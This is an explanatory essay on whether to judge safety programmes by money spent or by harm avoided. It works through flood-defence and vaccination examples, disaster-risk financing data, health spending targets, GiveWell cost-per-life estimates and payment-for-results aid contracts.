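# Measuring the success of safety spending: money spent or harm avoided

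## From money spent to harm avoided

Safety spending is money spent to make some harm rarer or less severe. Governments build flood walls and buy vaccines, factories fit guards to their machines, relief agencies keep cash ready for the next cyclone, and AI companies employ researchers to keep their systems from doing damage. To judge whether the spending worked, people can look at the size of the effort (dollars, staff, hours) or at the harm itself: how many people died, how much property was destroyed, and how much worse things would have been without the spending.

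Money spent on safety is fairly easy to count, but harm avoided is harder because it consists of things that did not happen. Most disagreements about how to judge safety programmes start from this difficulty.

### The chain from inputs to outcomes

Evaluators usually describe a programme as a chain of causes. The OECD, whose definitions aid agencies widely use, gives the standard version in its *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024). Inputs are the money, people, materials and institutions that go into a programme. Activities use these inputs to produce outputs, which lead to outcomes. An output is what the programme directly delivers, such as a shelter or a vaccination. An outcome is a change in the harm or risk that the programme exists to reduce. The glossary also uses "impacts" for longer-term and higher-level effects, but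 for safety spending "outcome" can cover both. An input measure counts only the resources at the start of the chain.

In disaster relief, an agency uses its inputs, budget and staff, to register households and send payments. The output is cash in people's hands, and the outcome is less hunger and distress. Christian, Dunsch and Heirman (2025) tested part of this chain with a randomised trial in Bangladesh and Nepal. Some households received cash within days of a flood, and others received the same assistance months later. The results suggest that paying early led to overall gains in food security and psychological well-being, rather than only moving the same benefit forward in time. Counting only the money handed over would have missed these gains, because both groups received the same assistance.

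A vaccination programme spends money on doses, refrigerators and nurses to run clinics. Its output is the number of children vaccinated, and its outcome is fewer deaths from measles. If the doses spoil in the heat on the way to the clinic, the output is the same but the children are unprotected.

Workplace safety spending can fail to prevent injuries if workers don't use the protection it buys. For example, a sawmill buys blade guards and hires a trainer. The outputs are guarded saws and trained workers, and the intended outcome is fewer lost fingers. But guards can slow the work down. If the workers take them off when the supervisor leaves, the mill can still report its outputs, but its injury rate stays the same.

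One reason not to look only at outcomes, the end of the chain, is that spenders have less control over them. As OECD notes, the team that runs a programme controls its outputs and can fairly answer for them. OECD's *Working Definitions* (2002) cautions that governments do not usually control outcomes completely, because outside factors also affect them. Each step along the chain brings a measure closer to what people care about but further from what the spender can answer for.

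### Structure, process and outcome

Medicine faced this difficulty long ago. In *Evaluating the quality of medical care*, the physician Avedis Donabedian (1966) sorted researchers' methods for judging doctors and hospitals into three approaches that health researchers still use: structure, process and outcome.

Structure means the setting in which care takes place, including buildings, equipment, staff qualifications and how the institution organises its finances. A safety budget is part of structure. The main advantage of information about structure is that it is concrete and easy to get. Relying on it means assuming that good facilities lead to good care, and Donabedian observed that the evidence for this link was often thin.

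Process means what doctors do, such as taking a full history, ordering the right tests and operating competently. Judging process shows whether doctors are applying existing medical knowledge, but it depends heavily on honest and accurate records. Donabedian cites one hospital whose pathologist reported uterine hyperplasia, an overgrowth of the lining of the womb, in 60 to 65 percent of tissue samples from a common procedure. When a researcher had the evidence checked, the true figure was between 5 and 8 percent.

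Outcome means recovery, restored function and survival. Few people dispute that these matter, and Donabedian called outcomes "the ultimate validators of the effectiveness and quality of medical care", but he also gave many reasons to use them with care. Many things besides treatment affect whether a patient recovers. Some results take decades to appear, which is too late to help anyone appraising the hospital now. A high death rate may show that something is wrong without showing where. Outcomes also depend on both how powerful medicine is and how well a particular doctor used it, so a patient may die even when the doctor did everything right.

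Donabedian's scheme has the same general structure as the results chain, although the links do not correspond exactly. He described care as an unbroken chain of means and intermediate ends, in which each end is a means to the next. His objections to judging care by its outcomes also apply to safety spending with little change, because a town can flood even when its flood agency has done everything right.

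### Counterfactuals, expected losses and proxies

The harm a programme avoids is the difference between the harm that occurs with it and the harm that would have occurred without it. What would have happened without the programme is called the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. Suppose that injuries at the sawmill fall from twelve a year to six after the guards arrive, but that the mill also closed its night shift, which alone would have reduced injuries to eight. The guards then prevented two injuries a year, although a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest six.

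A randomised trial estimates what would have happened without the spending by using a control group whose members differ from the rest only by chance. What the trial shows still depends on what the control group receives. In the trial by Christian and colleagues, the comparison households also got cash, but later, so the result is evidence about the value of paying sooner rather than the value of the cash itself.

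Many hazards strike too seldom for year-to-year comparisons to mean much, and analysts fall back on an average. Expected annual loss is the average yearly harm from a hazard. To find it, multiply the size of each possible loss by its yearly probability and add up the results:

expected annual loss = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + …

where each L is a possible loss and each p is the chance of that loss in a given year. The United States Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) calculates such figures for 18 natural hazards in every county. The formula in FEMA's *Expected Annual Loss* multiplies the value exposed to a hazard by the hazard's yearly frequency and by the share of the exposed value that it typically destroys.

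A single total of harm needs an exchange rate between deaths and money, even if one dislikes putting a price on a life. FEMA counts each fatality, or each ten injuries, as a loss of $11.6 million. The weight given to deaths can change whether a programme counts as a success. The political scientist Jamieson (2016), in *Disastrous Measures*, gives the example of earthquake building codes, which aim to keep a building standing while people get out but accept that it may be ruined. Such a code can succeed completely when judged by deaths and achieve very little when judged by property damage.

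The last basic term is proxy, a quantity that people measure because they cannot measure the thing of interest directly. Jamieson defines disaster risk reduction by its purpose of reducing deaths and economic damage, but explains that researchers can rarely measure it that way. Comparing losses fairly would require every community to face the same disaster at the same strength every year, and real disasters are rare and haphazard. Jamieson therefore proposes a proxy with three stages: a household, city or state is aware of what it could do to protect itself, has made a plan, and has carried the plan out. In a survey of Californians, most people were at the first stage. Jamieson concedes that reaching the last stage guarantees nothing, since disasters have badly hurt even the best-prepared countries.

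Money spent can also serve as a proxy for harm avoided. When a company cites its safety budget as evidence that it is safe, it asks its audience to accept an input in place of an outcome. How strong that evidence is depends on every step between the spending and any reduction in harm.

### A town and its flood

An invented example shows how these ideas fit together, and how little a good record can prove.

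A town faces a 2 percent chance each year of a flood that would cost it $500 million. In FEMA's terms, the town might have $2 billion of property in the flood's path, a quarter of which would be destroyed. Its expected annual loss is 0.02 × $500 million, or $10 million. The town council then spends $3 million a year on embankments and pumps, which halve the chance of a flood to 1 percent. The expected annual loss falls to $5 million, so the town avoids an average of $5 million in losses each year.

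Cost-effectiveness is cost divided by the additional outcome achieved. The town spends $3 million to avoid $5 million in flood losses, or 60 cents for each dollar of loss avoided, which is good value. The input measure would not show this, because it would still be $3 million if the engineers had put the embankment in the wrong place and left the risk at 2 percent.

If the chance of a flood is p each year, regardless of what happened in other years, the chance of 30 years without a flood is (1 − p)³⁰.

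| | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a flood | 2% | 1% |
| Expected annual loss | $10 million | $5 million |
| Chance of no flood in 30 years | about 55% | about 74% |
| Chance of at least one flood in 30 years | about 45% | about 26% |

If the town stays dry for all 30 years, the mayor will have little reason to credit the embankments, because a worthless programme would more likely than not have had the same record. A councillor who began by giving even odds to the programme halving the risk and to its doing nothing should now put the chance that it works at about 58 percent (0.74 divided by the sum of 0.74 and 0.55, before rounding). A flood would be somewhat more informative. If she learns only that the town flooded at least once, her confidence should fall to about 36 percent. Telling the two cases apart with any assurance would take centuries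 of records.

Suppose the programme works by stopping half of the floods that would otherwise have come. It then has about a 26 percent chance of stopping at least one flood in 30 years. In roughly three cases out of four, the town spends $90 million over that period and prevents nothing. The council's decision was still sound, because the savings in the remaining cases are large enough to bring the average across all cases to $150 million.

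All of this takes the 2 percent as given, but in practice somebody has to estimate it. The obvious method is to divide the number of past floods by the number of years on record, but as FEMA's *Annualized Frequency* points out, this gives a small area with no recorded events a frequency of zero. A town that had only been lucky would then have an expected annual loss of zero, and no flood programme there could be worth its cost.

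### What the measure is for

Whether to look at the $3 million, the $5 million or the 30 dry years depends on the reason for measuring. Robert Behn, a Harvard scholar of public management, lists eight reasons managers measure performance: to evaluate, control, budget, motivate, promote, celebrate, learn and improve. In *Why Measure Performance?*, he argues that no single measure suits all eight. Government Executive's *When Performance Measures are Counter-Productive* (2016) gives the example of schools, where a test that evaluates what pupils have learned may or may not also be a good way to motivate their teachers.

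A council allocating safety money needs to know what the next $3 million would buy in flood protection compared with, say, safer roads. For that it needs an estimate of risk reduction, however rough, and past spending is of little help.

Holding spenders to account is a different task, because the council is looking back at whether the flood manager did what she promised with the money. It would be unfair to dismiss or promote her because of one spring's rainfall, so the council will want invoices, inspection reports and the length of embankment finished, all of which she controls.

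Learning what works requires, above all, a comparison with what would have happened without the spending. Otherwise, even perfect figures on spending and losses cannot show that the spending reduced the losses. The flood-cash trial provided a useful comparison, but it was possible only because many households faced the same flood and the researchers could vary when each received its money. Researchers cannot run such a trial in a single town with a single embankment.

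Finally, forecasting questions, to which people assign probabilities and which a judge later settles, need an answer that anyone can look up by a fixed date. A question can ask whether a town will spend at least $3 million on flood defences next year, but not whether the programme will avoid $5 million of losses, because nobody can observe what the town would have lost without it. People who write these questions therefore tend to ask about budgets and event counts, even when the forecasters would much rather know about the risk.

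People hold four main views about which measure to trust, and the town's programme illustrates each. Some would count the money, here $3 million a year, because it is a definite sum that an outsider can check. Others would compare floods and losses with what would have happened otherwise, because the programme exists to reduce harm. A third group would estimate the risk reduction in advance, using the calculation that the yearly chance falls from 2 percent to 1 percent, because the council has to decide long before any record could guide it. A fourth group would test the embankments and pumps, because a pump that fails on a dry day will also fail in a flood.

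## The case for counting money

People who judge safety programmes by their spending can accept that spending is only the first step towards preventing harm. They argue that it is the step outsiders can see most clearly. When a town council pays a contractor for embankment work, a clerk records the payment, and an auditor can later match it to an invoice. The recorded amount stays the same whatever the weather, whereas the figure for losses avoided depends on an estimate of flood risk, and two competent engineers might produce very different estimates.

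Spending figures also come out quickly and in a common unit. IISD's *ODA in Historic Decline* gives preliminary figures for official development assistance (ODA), the standard measure of government aid. ODA from the main donor countries fell 23.1 percent in 2025, to $174.3 billion. The United States accounted for three-quarters of the drop, and Germany became the largest donor for the first time, with $29.1 billion. Nobody could have published figures for the deaths averted by each donor's aid that quickly.

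A government can also promise to spend a certain sum, and voters can check whether it did, whereas it would be rash to promise that floods will kill no more than forty people next year. Spending totals also suit forecasting questions, such as whether aid for 2026 will exceed $174.3 billion. The question's writer only has to name the data release, since preliminary figures may change.

### Finding neglected risks

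The advocates' best argument is that spending totals reveal neglect. *Financing Disaster Risk Reduction* (Kellett and Caravani, 2013) reviewed 20 years of aid and found that donors had committed very little of it to reducing disaster risk. Inter Press Service's *Financing of Disaster Risk Reduction Needs Urgent Reform* (2013) put the amount at $13.5 billion, or 40 cents in every $100 of development aid, during a period when disasters cost developing countries $862 billion. The Philippine Star (2013) reported that 19 countries, 12 of them low-income, had received only $2 per person over the 20 years. Evaluating individual projects would not have exposed this neglect, because the problem was that too few projects had been started.

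A spending total is more useful when compared with an estimate of expected losses. Gordon (2013), in *Exploring Existing Methodologies for Allocating and Tracking Disaster Risk Reduction*, makes this comparison for several countries. Peru budgeted about $70 million in 2012 for reducing vulnerability to disasters and responding to emergencies, while its expected annual loss from earthquakes alone was $447 million. Gordon warns against concluding that the two figures should match. If each dollar of prevention avoids more than a dollar of loss, a country can sensibly spend less than its expected loss. The gap is a reason to examine Peru's spending more closely, but it doesn't show how much Peru should spend.

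The United Nations Secretary-General made the advocates' case in a message the UN published in October 2025. Disaster risk reduction gets 2 percent of development aid and often less than 1 percent of government budgets. He called this a miscalculation, because each dollar invested in resilient infrastructure in developing countries saves $4 when disasters strike. The $4 figure is an estimate of harm avoided, and without it we couldn't tell whether 2 percent is too little, too much or about right.

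### Targets and how far governments met them

The best-known spending target in health dates from April 2001, when African heads of state met in Abuja, Nigeria, and pledged to allocate at least 15 percent of their annual budgets to improving health. Most of their governments have never reached it. The Global Fund (2010) counted six countries at or above 15 percent in 2007. A World Health Organization (WHO) report ten years after the pledge, summarised by KFF, found only Rwanda and South Africa. NextBillion's *African Governments Still Underfunding Health* (2013), also using WHO data, listed Liberia, Madagascar, Malawi, Rwanda, Togo and Zambia. For 2021, Human Rights Watch (2024) listed none of those six, only Cabo Verde and South Africa.

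Health spending shares changed in some countries below the threshold. NextBillion put the average share at 10.6 percent, up from 8.8 percent, and the WHO report found that 27 countries had raised their share since 2001 while seven had cut it. Some of the cuts were severe. According to Devex, Mozambique's share fell from 14.8 percent in 2001 to 7.8 percent in 2011, and Chad's from 13.8 percent to 3.3 percent. In Nigeria, which hosted the summit, no administration has committed more than 7 percent, as SciDev.Net reported in *Nigeria failing to meet healthcare funding commitments*. It is unclear how much of the overall rise the pledge caused.

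Sources disagree even about a target this simple. Inter Press Service's *African Countries Still Underfunding Health by as Much as 50 Percent* (2025) names Rwanda, Botswana and Cabo Verde as having consistently met the target. HEJNU's *African Health Ministers Renew Abuja Pledge to Raise Health Funding*, reporting from a summit in Kampala, states that no participating country has done so. The Inter Press Service article also begins by describing the pledge as 15 percent of GDP rather than of the government budget, which would be a far larger sum. For a government that spends a fifth of GDP, 15 percent of the budget is 3 percent of GDP.

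A target set as a share of a budget can also be met by shrinking the rest of the budget. Suppose a government spends $1 billion of a $10 billion budget on health. If a recession forces it to cut everything else until the budget is $6.7 billion, health's share rises from 10 percent to about 15 percent with no increase in health spending. The same problem applies to any pledge of a share, including an AI company's promise to devote a fraction of its computing power to safety.

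Donors have their own target of giving 0.7 percent of national income as aid. OECD's *International development co-operation* found that the 16 donors committed to the target gave an average of 0.54 percent in 2022, and five donors reached it in 2023.

The main push for spending targets in disaster reduction came during the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005–2015 plan that 168 governments adopted. Advocates proposed reserving a share of humanitarian and development funds for reducing disaster risk. Gordon recounts that the UN Secretary-General encouraged governments to consider setting targets for their own public spending. According to the OECD's *A Proposal to Establish a Policy Marker for Disaster Risk Management* (2014), the Global Platform, a UN disaster conference, later asked for measurable financing targets in Hyogo's successor agreement.

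Governments agreed to a vaguer target in the successor agreement, the Sendai Framework. One of its seven global targets is to "substantially enhance" international cooperation to support developing countries by 2030. The target doesn't specify an amount or share, so nobody could write a forecasting question about it with a clear answer.

Spending has stayed low since then. *Financing prevention and de-risking investment*, from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), estimates that as little as $2 of every $100 of development aid went primarily to disaster risk reduction between 2019 and 2023. Less than 3 percent of humanitarian aid went to prevention and preparedness. The World Economic Forum's *5 ways to fund disaster resilience for a safer future* (2025) gives a similar figure, but for the share of aid projects that cite risk reduction as an objective. The share of projects can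 differ widely from the share of dollars, because one dam may cost as much as a hundred training courses.

### What goes into a total

Anyone adding up safety spending has to decide when money counts as spent. A government might pledge $100 million at a conference, commit $60 million by signing contracts, and disburse $20 million by the end of the following year. All three figures are accurate, and any of them could appear in a headline. Disbursements are the safest evidence that something happened, but they are the last figures to become available.

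Inflation can also make spending appear to grow when it hasn't. Gordon reports that the Indian central government's budget for dedicated disaster schemes almost doubled in rupees between 2005 and 2011. In constant dollars, which remove the effect of rising prices, it stayed roughly level, averaging $5.14 billion a year. Because the population was growing, spending per person gradually fell.

Another choice is whose money to include. The Abuja target covers only government budgets, but governments provided just 44 percent of all health spending in the African Union in 2001, according to Devex. Local government spending is also easy to miss. In Peru's statistics, disaster spending by regions and municipalities was either absent or unreported.

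The largest differences come from deciding how much of a project counts as safety. The table shows three ways to record a hypothetical $100 million school-building project that includes $8 million to strengthen the buildings against earthquakes.

| Rule | Disaster-risk spending recorded |
|---|---|
| File the whole project under education | $0 |
| Count only the strengthening work | $8 million |
| Count the full cost of any project that includes risk reduction | $100 million |

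Each rule has an advantage. Recording zero avoids counting the same dollar under both education and disasters. The $8 million is closest to what most people mean by safety spending, but it is hard to separate from the other building costs if the safety comes from a better site or a different roof. The $100 million is easy to calculate and reflects that the whole school is safer, but it counts desks and paint as earthquake protection.

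Totals from real budgets vary just as widely depending on what is counted. In India's 2011–12 budget, dedicated disaster schemes made up 0.95 percent of spending. A researcher whose work Gordon summarises found 85 other schemes that might reduce disaster risk. Counted at full cost, they made up 32 percent of the budget. Peru's $70 million falls to about $6 million if only new, time-limited projects count, because its budget rules classify maintenance and much staff training as "activities" rather than projects.

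Disaster budgets also mix prevention with repair. About 80 percent of India's dedicated disaster money went to response funds. In the Philippines, disaster allocations rose by 44 percent in real terms from 2009 to 2011, mainly because of reconstruction after two typhoons rather than greater caution.

### How donors tag disaster-risk money

Before 2018, aid statistics tended to produce the zero in the school example. OECD explained in a 2014 proposal that its aid database gave each project one sector code, so an earthquake-resistant school appeared under education and its contribution to safety went unreported. The proposed solution was a policy marker, a label that donors attach to a project to show whether it pursues a particular aim. OECD's *Proposal to Establish a Policy Marker for Disaster Risk Reduction* (2017) set out the final version of the marker, which donors began using in 2019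 to report money spent in 2018.

The donor first asks whether any of the project's objectives meets the criteria, such as reducing an existing disaster risk. If none does, the project scores 0. If one does, the donor asks whether the project would have gone ahead without that objective. The project scores 2 (a "principal" objective) if it would not have, and 1 (a "significant" objective) if it would. The project's documents must state the aim explicitly. In the OECD's examples, reinforcing a city's public buildings against earthquakes scores 2, and a farming programme that includes better-protected crop stores scores 1.

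The invented school project would probably score 1, because the government wanted schools anyway. But the rules also give a 2 to any project that "directly and explicitly" contributes to one of the Sendai Framework's four priorities, one of which is investing in disaster risk reduction. Two honest officials could therefore score the school differently.

Neither score produces the $8 million. An analyst who adds up the full cost of projects scoring 2 will record either nothing or $100 million, depending on which score the official chose. If the analyst also includes projects scoring 1, the record will be $100 million either way. OECD's proposal lists quantifying the aid specifically directed to disaster risk reduction among the things the marker cannot do, and the reporting rules from OECD (2026) describe marker data as "descriptive rather than quantitative".

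A total can change a great deal depending on which scores are counted, as the similar markers for climate aid show. OECD's *Official Development Assistance for Climate in 2022* (2024) reports that 32.9 percent of the bilateral aid covered by the markers had climate objectives in 2021–22, but climate was the principal objective for only 40 percent of that money. Counting principal objectives alone would reduce the share to about 13 percent.

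Development Initiatives' *Will discussions on DRR financing materialise in Sendai?* welcomed the disaster marker but pointed out that it applies only to members of OECD's donor committee and so leaves out private donors, regional bodies and other governments. Reviewers have since applied the marker to the governments' own budgets in 16 countries for UNDRR's *Disaster Risk Reduction in Africa*. They separated direct spending, where risk reduction was the main aim, from indirect spending, where it was secondary, so readers can at least choose which total to use.

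Attempts to track this spending have mostly shown how little governments know about it. Gordon notes that over 90 percent of countries told the UN they considered disaster risk in public investment and planning, but only 11 percent could give budget figures for protecting investments such as roads and farms against hazards. In Panama, finance officials had to help other ministries identify the spending by hand, and then doubted the resulting estimate. Lee (2024) used the marker data to study aid portfolios and found a significant gap between what donors say and what they do. The marker is good enough for that kind of finding, since a donor that praises prevention but tags almost no projects should explain why.

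### What the money bought

The main objection to counting money is that a total doesn't show what the money bought. The $8 million for earthquake strengthening stays in the accounts even if the contractor leaves the steel out of the school walls, as does the town's $3 million for a misplaced embankment. Better accounting doesn't help, because the payment was real. A spending target can also do harm by drawing money away from something more useful. The G20 Disaster Risk Reduction Working Group acknowledges that extra spending in one area can have a high opportunity cost (the value of what the government gives up to pay for it), but argues that spending on disaster risk is especially low.

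Advocates reply that a budget of zero buys nothing, which is mostly right. A town that spends nothing on pumps has no pumps, whereas a town that spends $3 million may have good pumps or rusting ones. A total near zero is therefore usually a good reason to ask questions, but a large total is only weak evidence of safety. There are exceptions, such as a rule against building on the flood plain, which costs the council little and may prevent more damage than an embankment.

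Gordon thinks governments should track budgets first and assess their effects afterwards. For him, the "bottom line" is whether risk has fallen and how much of the fall is due to the spending. Governments rarely if ever check this, and to do so they would need consistent budget figures over many years.

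## The case for counting outcomes

People who judge programmes by outcomes look first at the effects, because those are what the public wants, whereas Gordon would have governments track their budgets first and look for effects afterwards. The public values a flood agency only for the protection it provides. A town would gladly accept the same protection for free, and its taxpayers would be right to complain if it spent $3 million and got no protection.

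Spending figures also don't show whether a programme is good or merely expensive. A flood budget may double because the agency is building twice as much embankment or because its contractor has doubled its prices.

### Cost per additional result

Written out in full, the formula for cost-effectiveness is:

cost-effectiveness = cost ÷ (outcome with the programme − outcome without it)

If the outcome is a harm, such as deaths, the subtraction is reversed so that the denominator is the number of deaths averted. A lower ratio means better value.

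In an invented example, vaccination programme A works in cities where most parents already take their children to a clinic, and programme B sends nurses to villages that have no clinic.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10 million | $4 million |
| Children vaccinated | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost per child vaccinated | $25 | $40 |
| Share who would have got the vaccine anyway | 90% | 10% |
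| Additional children vaccinated | 40,000 | 90,000 |
| Cost per additional child | $250 | about $44 |

Programme A spends more in total but less per child, and it reaches four times as many children. It is still much worse value, because nine in ten of those children would have been vaccinated without it.

The two percentages in this comparison don't have to be very accurate. That helps, because nobody can observe them directly, which is the usual complaint about outcome measures. If the true share for A were 80 percent instead of 90, its cost per additional child would halve to $125, and B would still be far cheaper. The share would have to fall to about 44 percent before A matched B. A rough survey of vaccination rates in similar places would probably be enough to choose between A and B.

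Additional vaccinations are still an output, and counting deaths averted instead can change whether A or B is the better buy. Suppose measles is so common in A's cities that every 100 additional vaccinations avert a death, while in B's remote villages it takes 1,000. Then A averts 400 deaths at $25,000 each and B averts 90 at about $44,000 each, so A is the better buy after all.

### Years of healthy life

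Deaths averted leave out a good deal. Some diseases disable many more people than they kill, and a death at 4 takes away more life than a death at 84. Health researchers therefore often use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. One DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + years lived with disability

For each death, researchers count how many more years a person of that age could have expected to live. For illness, they multiply the years spent ill by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Suppose a disease kills one child who could have expected another 70 years, and damages another child's sight for 50 years, with a weight of 0.2. The total is 70 + (50 × 0.2), or 80 DALYs. A programme that prevented both cases for $40,000 would cost $500 per DALY averted.

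The weight of 0.2 is a judgment about how bad it is to see poorly, and data on eyesight cannot settle it. GiveWell (2017), an American non-profit that researches charities and directs donations to them, sets its own "moral weights" to use alongside DALYs, for example to compare raising someone's income with averting a death. In 2020 it updated them using a survey of people similar to those its programmes reach. GiveWell accepts that donors may reasonably choose other weights, so two evaluators could agree on every fact about two programmes and still rank them differently.

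### Governments and their targets

The U.S. Congress' *Government Performance and Results Act of 1993* opens with the finding that waste and inefficiency in federal programmes undermine public confidence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Government Performance and Results Act (GPRA)*, this was the first law to require most federal agencies to set goals, measure performance and report back. Congress substantially modified the law in an act that took effect in January 2011.

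In the 1993 text, the U.S. Congress defined an outcome measure as "an assessment of the results of a program activity compared to its intended purpose". This is a weaker test than the cost-effectiveness formula because it compares results with a goal rather than with what would have happened without the program. For example, a flood agency that aimed for fewer than ten deaths could report success after a dry year even if it had done nothing.

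The Sendai Framework sets targets for both outcomes and activities. PreventionWeb's *Sendai Framework at a Glance* lists seven targets, four concerning harm and three concerning what governments do about it. The progress figures below come from UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Monitor data and analytics*, as of April 2026. The figures for deaths and people affected exclude COVID-19.

| Target | Type | Reported progress |
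|---|---|---|
| A. Deaths | Outcome | 0.75 per 100,000 people a year in 2016–2025, down from 2.12 in 2005–2014 |
| B. People affected | Outcome | 2,449 per 100,000 a year, up from 1,227 over the same periods |
| C. Economic losses relative to GDP | Outcome | Over $1 trillion in 2016–2025, more than 0.3% of reporting countries' GDP |
| D. Damage to infrastructure and services | Outcome | 92,947 facilities damaged or destroyed and over 1.6 million service disruptions in 2016–2025 |
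| E. National and local strategies | Activity | 151 countries with a national strategy, up from 56 in 2015 |
| F. International cooperation | Activity | Under $1 billion in recorded financial flows in 2025 |
| G. Early warning systems | Activity | 128 countries, up from 55 in 2015 |

Of the first two outcomes, the death rate fell by 65 percent while the rate of people affected doubled. *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (UN Statistics Division, 2026) attributes the fall to better life-saving and the rise to growing exposure to hazards. This is plausible, since a family that escapes a cyclone may still lose its house. Whether disasters became less harmful overall depends on how one weighs lives against houses.

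Even the death rate is less certain than it looks, because UNDRR has revised its baseline. In an earlier release, based on data up to 2023, UNDRR put the 2005–2014 rate at 1.62 and the decline at 49 percent. It now puts the 2005–2014 rate at 2.12, which makes today's rate of 0.75 a fall of 65 percent. With the older baseline, the fall would be 54 percent, so about 11 points of the reported decline come from the revision. More countries report now than at the time of the earlier release, which may explain the change.

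The activity targets show steadier progress and are easier for a government to meet by its own efforts. By November 2026 the number of countries reporting early warning systems had reached 136, according to allAfrica's *From Japan to Rwanda, Early Warnings Are Saving Lives* (2026). The same article cites a UN finding that disaster mortality is 6.1 times lower in countries with stronger systems than in those with weaker ones. This is a correlation, and countries that can afford good warning systems can usually afford strong buildings and hospitals too, so the warnings explain only part of the difference.

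Warnings also don't protect people who can't act on them. Down To Earth's *One in three people unable to act on disaster warnings* (2026) describes a survey of more than 143,000 people in 140 countries and territories. Among adults who had been through a disaster in the previous five years, 80 percent received a warning, but 36 percent of those warned could not take any protective action. In low-income countries, 64 percent received a warning and 48 percent of those took action, so fewer than a third of the people affected both received a warning and acted on it. Counting warnings in those countries would give a success rate about twice as high as counting the people who were warned and took protective action.

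### What it costs to save a life

GiveWell judges spending by its outcomes more thoroughly than most governments do. Its account of how it estimates impact (GiveWell, 2021, last updated in November 2025) gives two cost figures for each of its four main life-saving programmes, averaged over grants from 2022 to 2024.

| Programme | Cost per output | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child | $3,500 |
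| Malaria medicine | $7 per child treated | $4,000 |
| Incentives for vaccination | $146 per additional infant vaccinated | $4,500 |
| Malaria nets | $6 per net delivered | $5,500 |

Cost per output is a poor guide to cost per life saved. Vaccinating an additional infant costs about 24 times as much as delivering a net, yet the vaccination programme saves lives more cheaply.

GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023, since updated) shows how malaria medicine in Nigeria can cost a few dollars per child but thousands per life saved. Each monthly course costs $1.37 and a child gets 4.4 courses on average, for a total of about $6. About 70 percent of malaria deaths fall in the high season, and the medicine cuts those deaths by an estimated 46 percent, so it should prevent roughly a third of a year's malaria deaths among the children who take it. GiveWell combines this with the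 local death rate and allows for the chance that a donation displaces another funder's money. The result is about $3,000 per life, or one life for every 500 children treated, nearly all of whom would have survived without the medicine.

GiveWell calls its estimates "often highly uncertain" and advises against taking them literally. It rounds the cost per life saved up to the nearest $500 because its models aren't precise enough to distinguish smaller differences. Some inputs are educated guesses, such as whether a programme will work as well in a new place as it did in the original trial. Costs also vary widely around the average. For two malaria medicine grants in March 2024, the estimated cost per life saved was about $3,500 in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo. In 2011 GiveWell checked a published estimate it had been relying on and found errors that made it wrong by a factor of about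 100.

A more basic limit is that the $4,500 is a forecast built from earlier trials, death rates and costs. GiveWell finalises each estimate shortly before making the grant and does not correct it afterwards, although it has begun to review some grants two or three years later. Nobody has counted the children who survived because of the grants, and there is no way to tell them apart from those who would have lived anyway.

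Large sums nevertheless depend on these figures. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that it would raise its commitment for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. It cited GiveWell's estimates to support its belief that its earlier funding had saved over 100,000 lives. The four programmes in the table are the easier ones to assess, and GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) shows that 71 percent of that year's funds went to other programmes.

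### Paying for results

A funder that wants outcomes could pay for them directly. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, designed a contract of this kind called cash on delivery. In *Cash on Delivery*, Birdsall, Mahgoub and Savedoff (2010) complain that aid donors end up "buying things instead of buying development", because schools and textbooks are quicker to count than educated children. In their design, the donor and a government agree on a measure of progress, and the donor pays a fixed amount for each unit. The government decides how to make the progress and may spend the payments as it likes. An independent auditor checks the results, and the contract, results and payments are all public. The payments come on top of existing aid.

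The main example is primary schooling. The donor pays $20 for each pupil who reaches the final year and sits a standard test, up to the number enrolled in that year at the start. It pays $200 for each pupil beyond that number. If 100,000 were enrolled at the start and 110,000 later sit the test, the government receives $2 million for the first 100,000 and another $2 million for the extra 10,000. Pupils' scores don't affect the payment, which removes one reason to falsify them, but the government must publish the results so that parents can judge the schools.

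One objection is that a government might steal money it can spend freely. Birdsall and colleagues reply that all aid is open to theft. Ordinary aid pays against receipts whether or not any child learns anything, while a cash-on-delivery donor has at least got the result it paid for. The United Kingdom and Ethiopia set up the first scheme based on the model. According to Perakis and Savedoff's *An Introduction to Cash on Delivery Aid for Funders* (2014), Britain offered between £50 and £100 for each additional student who sat a grade 10 exam, and again for each who passed, up to £10 million a year from 2012 to 2014. The rates were higher for girls and for students in poorer-served regions. Whether such contracts improve results depends on how governments respond to being paid for each result.

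The design's weak point is its use of the starting number as the counterfactual. If the school-age population was already growing by 5 percent, 5,000 of the extra 10,000 pupils would probably have come anyway, and the donor has paid $1 million for them. The contract also needs an outcome that happens often and changes gradually, such as school completion or child deaths. A donor who paid the flood-prone town for every year without a flood would pay in 98 years out of 100 even if the embankments did nothing.

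### Luck and other people's work

Advocates of outcome measures mostly accept that a manager's results also depend on luck and on other agencies, but they argue that the solution is a better comparison.

The most reliable comparison is a control group, like the households in the flood-cash trial that received their money later. An agency that can't afford to reach every district in the first year can create a control group by drawing lots to decide which districts go first. Such comparisons are rare in disaster work. Jamieson found that case studies of risk reduction generally had no controls and seldom considered other explanations for success. Governments graded their own progress under the Hyogo Framework, so they had an incentive to grade generously.

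When random assignment isn't possible, evaluators can adjust for risk. They estimate how many deaths to expect given the difficulty of the task, and compare that with the actual number. Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients. The first takes the sickest people in the region. An analyst would expect 60 deaths based on their ages and illnesses, but 50 occur. The second takes healthier patients, with 20 expected deaths and 30 actual ones. Although the first hospital has the higher death rate, it is very likely the better one, because fewer of its patients died than expected.

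*Setting, measuring and monitoring targets for reducing disaster risk* (Mitchell, Guha-Sapir and colleagues, 2014) proposed a target for the agreement that became the Sendai Framework: halve disaster deaths by 2030, relative to the number of people exposed to hazards. Governments instead chose to measure deaths per 100,000 of the whole population and set no figure for the reduction. Adjusting for exposure would have been fairer to countries hit by many storms, but it can also hide progress. If a government moves half the people living on a flood plain elsewhere, it may halve flood deaths while the death rate per exposed person stays the same.

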